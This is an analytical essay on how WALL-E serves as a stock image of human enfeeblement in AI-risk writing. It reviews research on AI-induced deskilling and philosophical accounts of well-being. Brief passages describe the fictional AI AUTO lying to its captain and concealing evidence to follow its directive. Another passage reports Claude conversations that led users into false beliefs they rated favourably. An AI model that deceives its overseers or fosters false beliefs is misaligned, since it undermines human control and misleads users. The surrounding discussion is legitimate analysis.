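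The Center's list was getting press attention by the spring of 2023. *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios* (Gendron, 2023), published in Business Insider on 15 April, appears to cover it, since its headline runs from weaponization to power-seeking, the first and last of the eight hazards in the 2022 paper.

At the end of May, the Center drew much more coverage with a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement was too short to explain how AI might do such harm, so reporters turned to the Center's website. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed four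 of the Center's scenarios, including enfeeblement, in which humans become dependent on AI "similar to the scenario portrayed in the film Wall-E."

OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reprinted the BBC's list. IBTimes UK's *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity* gave the scenarios in the same order, including that people could become dependent on AI "just like the scenario" in the film. It was probably based on the BBC's article too, which would make both reports copies of the BBC's use of the film. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023) kept the warning about dependence but left out the film.

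The comparison became simpler as it spread. Hendrycks and Mazeika had written "not unlike", the Center wrote "similar to", and IBTimes UK wrote "just like". The news reports dropped the loss of self-government, the most serious part of the original sentence, and kept only dependence. Websites that went through the Center's whole list kept more of the original idea. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* describes humanity becoming "disempowered and reliant on machines", and DailyAI used the heading "Societal enfeeblement", which at least shows that the problem goes beyond individuals.

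Hinton, Altman and the others supported the statement, which doesn't mention enfeeblement, so their support wasn't an endorsement of the comparison. *WALL-E* is also an odd illustration for a warning about extinction, since its humans survive for 700 years and then return to Earth. Nor does it fit the broader definition of existential risk that Hendrycks and Mazeika use, because the passengers' loss isn't permanent.

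The BBC also quoted critics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had said that AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause the disasters of science fiction, and that talk of them distracted from the harm it was already doing. His first objection is weaker now, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. It also applied less to enfeeblement than to the other scenarios, since people can come to depend on a fairly simple tool such as a navigation app. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, was more worried about automated decisions that people can neither understand nor contest. The Axiom's captain is in much the same position until AUTO plays him the secret recording, but the Center's list cited the film only as an example of dependence.

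The Center for AI Safety itself later stopped using the film. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into four categories, and the Center's main page on the subject, *AI Risk*, now follows the same scheme. Enfeeblement no longer has its own entry. It comes up under the "AI race", where companies automate more and more work to beat their competitors until people have ceded "control of civilization to AI." The page doesn't name *WALL-E*, which would have been a poor illustration of such a race because it has no competing companies.

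The proposed remedies have changed along with the explanation. Russell called for a cultural movement, whereas the Center for AI Safety recommends safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions, international agreements and public control of general-purpose AI. The Axiom is a useful warning about public control. Buy n Large was both the government and the ship's owner, so the government already controlled the passengers' machines, and this didn't help them.

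### A spiral of dependence

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), intended as a chapter of an AI safety textbook, again gave enfeeblement its own entry. In their account, people hand over one small mental task after another, and each decision makes sense by itself. But people gradually lose the skills, confidence and judgment to manage without AI, so they hand over more. Grey and Segerie write that the film "somewhat represents" where this ends.

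Grey and Segerie add a point that Hendrycks's examples lack, which is that someone who lets AI handle their finances, career and relationships may lose the ability to recognize bad advice as well as practical skills. If so, the decline would be hard to notice, because people would be losing the judgment they needed to notice it. They compare this with satellite navigation, which they say has weakened people's sense of direction. The comparison is only partial, since a driver who ends up in the wrong town knows that something has gone wrong, while a person who gets poor career advice may never find out.

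Grey and Segerie also explain how individual dependence could become a problem for society. When companies and public bodies automate hiring, lending, diagnosis and legal decisions, people lose the officials who used to make judgments on their behalf. A person who has kept all her skills would still be stuck if nobody at the bank could overrule its software. The film supports this part of their account best, because a passenger who got out of her chair and learned to read would still have had no way to appeal against Directive A113.

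The film and the textbook differ on whether people could recover. Grey and Segerie think a society might dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible, even if people can see the danger. The Axiom's passengers return to Earth within days of learning that they can, and keep their robots. Earlier in the chapter, Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover from it and existential if it could not. By that standard, the film shows a catastrophe that people recover from, so "somewhat" is a fair word.

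They could have made more of the film by including AUTO. The captain believes AUTO's false report about EVE's memory and has no way to check it, which is a compact example of the misplaced trust they describe over several paragraphs.

### Why AUTO drops out

AUTO is probably absent because writers who list AI risks give each one its own entry, and sometimes its own example, while the film combines several. AUTO hides the plant and lies about EVE because lying serves its orders, and Hendrycks and Mazeika explain in their entry on deception why a machine might do so without malice. AUTO also pursues an outdated order against the wishes of the people aboard, which is close to their entries on badly specified goals and on values that a powerful group has locked in. Buy n Large would fit under the concentration of power, which Grey and Segerie treat separately. This leaves only the people in the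 chairs as an example of enfeeblement.

This makes the lists tidy but hides how the risks could combine. On the Axiom, for example, the passengers are easier to deceive because they know nothing about Earth, and the deception keeps them from learning about it.

Robotics researchers have focused on the film's robots instead of its passengers. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve how robots behave, lists the decisions made by the robots in *WALL-E* and labels what is wrong with each. It tags AUTO as violent and attributes AUTO's behaviour to a conflict between its directive and the captain's wish to return to Earth. One tag describes AUTO shocking the captain. This seems to be a mix-up, since the shock disables WALL-E and the captain flinches away from the taser.

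*SciFi-Benchmark* also labels WALL-E, the hero, as disobedient for doing anything besides compacting rubbish, and EVE as lacking empathy for putting her mission ahead of his feelings. By this scoring, the film gives no simple rule about obedience, because WALL-E saves the passengers by departing from his instructions, while AUTO imprisons them by following its own.

### How standard is the image?

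"Stock example" is a fair description, but "standard image" is a little too strong. Of eight prominent passages on enfeeblement, or on drifting into dependence, five name the film:

| Passage | Names *WALL-E*? | Main losses described | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | Yes | Knowledge, self-government | "The Machine Stops" |
| *On Controllability of AI* (2020) | No | Power to refuse machines' decisions | None |
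| *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) | No | Physical and mental ability | None |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) | Yes | Know-how, self-government | None |
| Hendrycks (2023) | Yes | Strength, skill, then control | Maps, spellcheckers, contact lists |
| The Center's list, as the BBC reported it (2023) | Yes | Independence | None |
| Center for AI Safety, later risk page | No | Control of civilization | None |
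| Grey and Segerie (2025) | Yes | Skill, confidence, judgment | Satellite navigation |

The five uses come from fewer than five independent sources. Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote two of them and directs the organization behind a third. Grey and Segerie cite his work in their entry on enfeeblement. The fifth is from Russell, who was already using Forster's story before he wrote about the film. Eight passages are also too few to show how common the comparison is in a field that publishes thousands of papers.

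None of the five mentions AUTO or Buy n Large. They also pay little attention to the passengers' bodies, which dominated the arguments among film critics. Only Hendrycks says that the passengers can't walk, and he doesn't mention their weight. The five mostly use the film to illustrate the loss of skill and self-government, and so avoid the stereotype that Engber objected to.

Outside research, the film's title has started to serve as a name for the problem. Golovlev (2025), in *Navigating the Phyiscal and Cognitive Dangers of AI*, a post on his personal blog, calls over-reliance on AI the "WALL-E effect" and says it worries him more than the usual talk of robots taking jobs. He admits that the film exaggerates, then describes catching himself letting ChatGPT do his writing. He covers the sedentary comfort and the loss of physical and intellectual abilities, but not the loss of self-government.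 He also explains where the name comes from, so he evidently didn't expect his readers to recognize it.

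## Does relying on AI weaken people's abilities?

The "WALL-E effect" is supposed to cover both a blogger who lets ChatGPT do his writing and a passenger who has never walked, but the blogger can still write. The film combines at least four claims about relying on machines, and each needs its own evidence:

- People lose skills they already have, and perform worse when the tool is gone.
- People who learn with the tool's help never acquire the skill.
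- People stop noticing the tool's mistakes.
- These losses build up across a society until they are hard to reverse.

Researchers use "deskilling" both for losing a skill and for failing to learn it. The film is mostly about failing to learn, since only the passengers who boarded on Earth had abilities to lose. The evidence on AI is also strongest for failing to learn, because experiments have repeatedly found that people learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that people lose skills they already have comes mainly from one study of doctors, and the evidence on unnoticed mistakes is indirect. Nobody has tested whether the losses build up across a society.

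### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

The study of doctors took place at four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

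The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

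The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. That would take a rate of 28.4% down to about 21.5%, so these differences in age and sex don't explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which is reassuring, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a small change.

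Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so the doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. A bad habit would probably be easier to correct than a lost skill, but the two would look the same in these figures. Following the doctors after the clinics switched the software off for good would help show which had happened.

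The patients may also have been better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the 6-point loss in unaided examinations are both right, a clinic detects more overall once it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations, since 43% of the 8.1-point gain roughly equals 57% of the 6-point loss. But if the same doctors worked in both arms of those trials, exposure to AI could have worsened their unaided work and made the software look better than it was.

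But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, calls Okumura and colleagues' study of similar software a reassuring signal. There are only a few studies and they disagree, so it's too early to say that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learning mathematics and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it ran in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only its usual materials.

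KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test that everyone took unaided. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both AI groups had learned far more than the students without AI, when the GPT Base group had learned less and the other group about the same. The experiment doesn't show whether the GPT Base group caught up later.

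Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with adults. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could also ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

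The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), so the AI users learned less on average. They finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The 17% losses reported in the two experiments are calculated differently. In the Turkish school, the loss is relative, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would score about 50. Among the programmers, it is 17 percentage points, a relative loss of about a quarter. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, so the true figure may be slightly smaller.

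The researchers think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the ideas that the quiz tested.

The programmers had little reason to learn Trio, though. They spent about an hour on the study for a flat fee of $150 and were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could. People who expected to use the library in their jobs might have studied it more carefully. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result, however, because the study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants.

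Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of their comparison group. In an early trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. These were paid online workers who wanted to finish, so their cheating doesn't show that they couldn't manage alone. But this kind of cheating will make longer studies difficult, because researchers can't watch people's screens for years.

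*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions from ten years of ordinary use of a tutoring program. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do for them. They also did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Researchers didn't assign students to use or avoid ChatGPT, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but it suggests the effect isn't limited to short research sessions.

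### The essay-writing study

The study that attracted the most attention is less convincing. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and used it to estimate how strongly different areas of the brain were connected. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

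ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called the harm from using ChatGPT "cognitive debt", a phrase many later papers have used. Some press coverage went further than the study, and Kosmyna told IBM, "This isn't about being smart or not smart."

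In a detailed comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as this one had. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they corrected for doing so many. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 positive results by chance even if ChatGPT had no effect.

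Stanković and colleagues also object that the researchers counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Stanković and colleagues add that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had no help, which doesn't fit the idea that people accumulate more cognitive debt the more they rely on tools.

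Even without these problems, most of the results wouldn't show that anyone had lost an ability. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences have less to remember, so we would expect them to quote those sentences badly. Weak connectivity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of it. The relevant session is the one in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and its 18 participants were divided between two groups.

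### Help that leaves the learner something to do

GPT Tutor shows that the design of the help matters, because it prevented most of the harm that GPT Base caused. Shen and Tamkin found a similar divide among people who all had the same assistant. They watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
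| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%, roughly half the score of the programmers without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

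*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that partly addresses this problem. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. The researchers varied the cost of asking for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaced a person's own reasoning. But because people chose whether to ask, some of the difference may be due to weaker solvers asking more.

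Competitive programmers who already do well seem to be less affected by relying on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached two elite contests that don't allow AI. The researchers suggest that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to practise more effectively and screens out those who use it to avoid practising. If so, tests without AI would help employers and universities tell the two groups apart, even when their everyday work looks the same.

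AI can also improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published a randomized trial in 2025 in which physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from an interactive class on the same material. They tested the students soon after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered months later. But it rules out the simplest version of the enfeeblement reading, that any machine that helps people makes them less able.

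GPT Tutor gives students hints instead of answers, which makes it a modest working example of Russell's parent who won't tie the child's shoelaces. In the Turkish school, though, the researchers decided which students got it. Outside the experiment, a student who tires of hints can open another program and ask for the answer. Schools can prevent this during a lesson or a test, but they have much less control over homework.

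### Mistakes that nobody notices

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean following a machine's wrong answer. A direct test would be to plant mistakes in a tool's output and count how many of them people catch. To show that using the tool makes people worse at catching mistakes, researchers would also have to compare regular users with newcomers, or follow the same people over time. None of the experiments above did so.

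Shen and Tamkin's quiz had three kinds of question, and the AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare the kinds of question, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, it is a serious problem for companies that have AI write code and expect people to check it, because junior programmers who learned with AI would be furthest behind in the skill they need to supervise it.

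But people can miss a mistake because they don't know enough to recognize it or because they have stopped looking. A quiz that asks people to find the error tests only their knowledge, because they already know there is one to find. If the Polish doctors did search less carefully after getting used to the software, they are a better example of people who stopped looking.

### Handing decisions to Claude

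Outside the laboratory, the largest study of what people hand over to AI is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- The conversation could lead the user to believe something false.
- The user was leaving moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner was a bad person.
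- The user was handing over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude had written.

One version of Claude filtered out conversations where these risks were negligible, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level of each other. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" is within one level of every rating except "none".

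Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had cut off relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers regard these figures as minimums, since many people who regret following advice never come back to say so. But false alarms could also make the figures too high. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce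 a rate of 0.05% from false alarms alone.

The most troubling result is that users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three risks in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also scored above average. But when users had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted, the ratings were well below average.

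People therefore rated Claude lower for harm they had noticed, but not for false beliefs they still held. This is some evidence that people miss an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show that using AI made them worse at spotting mistakes. Users often arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it, and they might have welcomed the same answer from a friend.

The ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts designed to bring out these risks to test a program that scores Claude's answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of risky ones much. So the scores didn't reflect the users' apparent preference for risky conversations, but they didn't counteract it either.

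The study doesn't measure anyone's abilities, and even a capable writer can send a message that Claude wrote and later regret it. Some users seemed unable to cope alone and asked about things as basic as whether to shower or eat first. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had made them that way, because they examined each conversation separately and had no record of how the same person had managed before.

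*Who's in Charge?* is more relevant to the other half of enfeeblement, the loss of self-government. A user who answers "perfect" and sends whatever Claude has drafted exercises little more control than the Axiom's captain does when he says "Uh". Unlike him, she can close the program and write the message herself.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They don't count this as disempowering, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on her own values. Shen and Tamkin mention accountants, who had more time for tax strategy once software took over the arithmetic.

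People can't always tell in advance which skills are safe to lose. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. Most drivers can do without the skill, but a navy may need it when satellite navigation fails.

A lost skill therefore matters most if people need it to check the tool, to cope when the tool fails or to decide what they want. For example, a programmer who forgets syntax is in much less trouble than one who can't tell that a program is wrong. Shen and Tamkin used similar reasoning when they designed their quiz. They concentrated on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, and left out questions that required people to write code, partly because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

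Finding adenomas is also a skill worth keeping for now, because the Polish doctors still had to work without the software on some days. If every clinic used AI for every examination, a decline in unaided detection would do patients little harm until the software broke down or missed something the doctor used to catch.

### Do the losses build up across a society?

No study has shown that relying on AI weakens people's abilities, or that such losses would be hard to reverse. The concern rests on a plausible mechanism, some mathematical modelling and experiments on individuals.

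*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students could enter the spiral of dependence that Grey and Segerie describe, which it calls a "cognitive debt cycle." *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces this proposal to Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 299 students in science and technical subjects. A survey can show which habits go together, but showing the cycle itself would require testing the same students repeatedly. Students with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful with it, which is some reason to doubt that people will grow out of this dependence.

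A group can also lose understanding that no single member ever had. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes another use of "cognitive debt", for a team's fading shared understanding of the software it maintains. If AI wrote most of the program, there may be nobody who can explain how it fits together. Testing the programmers one by one wouldn't reveal this, because each of them might still be excellent.

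*Cognitive Debt* (2026) extends the idea to a whole society in a mathematical model. Each person has a stock of unaided ability, k, and a debt, b, made up of work produced with AI that she couldn't reproduce, check or correct. In each period, she chooses the share of her difficult thinking to hand to AI, a, and the effort to put into practising without it, x. Using AI only as a tutor or checker counts as a = 0, because she still has to reason for herself. Under these definitions, a society could look productive while its abilities declined, because AI would cover the gap. But nobody has measured k or b for a real population, so we can't tell from the model whether this is happening.

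*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only on a small scale. AI companies have an enormous number of usage records, but these show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether beginners are acquiring them. The paper states explicitly that it does not claim current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

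The problem could stay hidden for years. Most of today's experienced workers learned their jobs before chatbots existed, so a company could become more productive with AI while its trainees learned less than their predecessors had. The company would notice only when the experienced workers retired.

Losses could also spread through teaching, which is what worries Russell. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the earlier Turkish study, thinks teachers may be using AI to replace their own work on lessons and homework, with poor results. The title of the unreviewed draft, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", is a strong claim. Even if it's right, an experiment at one chain of schools doesn't show that each generation will teach the next less well.

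A study that could test the claim about society would have to measure several things:

- **Unaided ability.** Researchers would have to give representative samples of people the same supervised tests for many years, including people who grew up before chatbots and people who grew up with them.
- **Use of AI.** They would need to know how much people used it and whether it replaced their practice or supported it. Ideally, some schools or workplaces would get the tools later than others, by lot, to provide a comparison.
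- **Error detection.** People would have to check AI work containing planted mistakes, without knowing how many there were.
- **Collective ability.** Hospitals, power companies and software teams would have to try running without AI for a while, as a drill.
- **Recovery.** Researchers would have to take the tools away from people whose abilities had declined and record how long they took to relearn.

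*ARCHES* proposed continual testing of this kind in 2020, mainly to detect a decline. A slow decline would take time to detect. Suppose average ability fell by 0.02 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Researchers would have to test about 15.7/d² people in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting one year's decline would therefore require testing about 39,000 people each time. After ten years, the decline would be 0.2 standard deviations, and testing about 390 people each time would be enough.

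Small losses that built up over ten years would therefore be easy to find, but only after they had happened. Finding them wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because school closures, curriculum changes and many other things also affect test scores, so researchers would need the comparison groups from the start.

Even less research has examined whether people could recover lost abilities. None of the learning experiments described here measured how long people who had fallen behind took to catch up. Recovery would depend partly on whether anyone was left to teach them. If a few thousand people still knew how to do a job well, a society that wanted the skill back could start training others immediately. Researchers should therefore measure average ability and also count the people who can still do essential work unaided, because the average could fall a long way while enough teachers remained.

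## Would the passengers' life be bad if they were content?

The Axiom's passengers are safe and well fed, and they rarely complain about the ship. Anyone who treats them as a warning has to say what is missing from their lives. Pointing out that they can't walk or choose where they are going isn't enough, because some people would accept both limits for a life without hunger, work or war.

The captain tells AUTO that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live. The line is the same in the screenplay, *wall e script*, and in the film dialogue that IMDb quotes. Just before it, he says that Earth is in trouble and that he can't sit and do nothing, because that's all anyone on the ship has ever done. So by "live" he seems to mean doing something that matters. But he hasn't asked the thousands of people he speaks for, and earlier the same day he was relieved to hear that the ship wasn't going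 anywhere.

### How content are they?

The film's passengers are comfortable but don't seem especially happy. The ship's computer promises them "everything you need to be happy," but two men can't think of anything they want to do. Mary complains that every virtual date has been a disaster and that the men are all superficial. When the captain loses heart halfway through his anniversary announcement, a stage direction in *wall e script* describes the listening passengers as "just as bored as the Captain."

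The passengers' boredom makes the film's case against the ship too easy, since nearly everyone agrees that boredom is bad. A better test is to suppose that Buy n Large provides entertainment so good, or drinks containing a drug so pleasant, that nobody is ever bored or lonely, while everything else stays the same. The rest of this section calls these people the contented passengers.

### Three accounts of a good life

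In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and they disagree about the contented passengers.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Suppose a contented passenger spends each of her 16 waking hours at a pleasure level of 3, for a total of 48. Suppose also that a settler on the recovering Earth spends ten hours in company and farm work at a level of 6, then six hours hungry and sore at -2, which also comes to 48. A hedonist would have to call the two days equally good. On this view, the life the captain wants is better than merely surviving on the ship only if it feels better.

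Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. A passenger who wants a drink gets one almost immediately, so by this standard her life is going well. Some versions count only the wants she would have if she were better informed, and these are more useful to critics of the ship. Mary, for example, doesn't know that the ship has a pool, and she spends the evening in it once she finds out. But better information wouldn't necessarily make a passenger want to leave. The captain still chose Earth after seeing EVE's recordings of a wasteland, but another passenger might see them and prefer to stay on the ship.

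Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most of the lists include knowledge, achievement and friendship. The contented passengers know almost nothing about where they are, and they achieve little because robots do everything for them. Whether they lack friendship is less clear, because they talk to friends all day, and friendships conducted by video still count. However, nothing aboard requires passengers to help one another, and when John falls out of his chair, the others glide past him.

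Dreher's complaint that the passengers don't use their human capacities is closest to this third account, as is most of the enfeeblement reading. It is hard to say who should decide what goes on the list. A contented passenger could fairly ask why she should think her life is going badly because it fails a standard she has never held. Parfit suggested a compromise, that the best life consists of enjoying things that are worth enjoying. The contented passengers and a miserable scholar would then each have only part of what makes a life good.

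### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He asked whether readers would plug in for life, expected them to refuse, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

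Nozick suggested that people want to do things, not just experience doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person. He called someone floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob" because there is no answer to whether such a person is brave or kind.

The Axiom's passengers really do drink their drinks and talk to their friends, so the ship isn't Nozick's experience machine. Its robots are closer to his "result machine", which would produce in the world any result its user could have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. He proposed that people want to live, "an active verb", in contact with reality, and the captain makes much the same protest 34 years later.

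Hedonists can now cite experiments in partial reply to Nozick. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine by mistake and could return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The figure was 87% if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison and 50% if they would wake up as rich artists in Monaco. He suggested that many people who refuse Nozick's machine are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether or not it is real.

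Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of his participants rejected the original experience machine. Opinion was almost evenly divided when he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to get such experiences from a pill than from a machine, so some of the reluctance may be about the tank and the electrodes.

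These results weaken Nozick's argument but do not defeat it. More than half of De Brigard's students would have swapped a familiar life for an unknown one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure. The studies also measure what people would choose, which may not be what is best for them.

De Brigard's question fits the passengers better than Nozick's does, because they were born on the ship. Viewers who find the Axiom repellent are imagining leaving their own lives to move there, while a passenger would have to imagine leaving the only home she has known. The captain stammers when he first faces that idea, so some of the viewers' horror may be the same attachment to the familiar that makes him nervous.

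### Wants that fit the ship

Desire theories are harder to defend when people's circumstances have shaped what they want. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) through Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in severe poverty may learn to want very little because wanting more would only make them miserable.

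Unlike the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the contented passengers have never seen what they are missing. From the nursery onwards, they learn to want what the ship supplies. One test of such contentment is to offer people the missing option and see whether their wants change. Mary, John and the captain all come to want something different when this happens to them, but the screenwriters chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence of how real people would respond.

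Adaptive preferences are a problem for Russell's proposal to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Suppose a passenger wants ten things and the ship supplies six. The ship could supply the other four, or it could raise her daughter to want only the six. Either way, the share of satisfied wants rises from 60% to 100%, and the second way probably takes fewer resources.

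Whether an action gives the captain what he wants depends on the timing. At lunchtime he wants life to go back to normal, but by that night he wants to take everyone home. When AUTO's assistant hides the plant, it gives him what he wanted at lunchtime. A machine designed to please him might also have hidden it.

Russell told 80,000 Hours that it is important to distinguish what people do from what they prefer. His example was fossil fuels, which people keep burning even though they don't want a largely uninhabitable Earth. That distinction helps when people have a better preference they aren't acting on. A contented passenger has no such preference, because life on the ship formed both her habits and wishes.

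In the same interview, Russell explained his complaint that social media algorithms change what users want. An algorithm rewarded for clicks could learn to make its users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to please. He admitted that this was hypothetical, because he hadn't seen the companies' code. He proposed a rule that recommendation systems shouldn't use reinforcement learning, because he thinks it tends to change users instead of learning what they want.

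### Acceptance as evidence

Russell gave an extreme example of adaptation from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go* (2005), in which clones accept that their purpose is to supply organs to other people. He told 80,000 Hours that the sad part of the story is that people are "so plastic" that they could adapt even to that fate.

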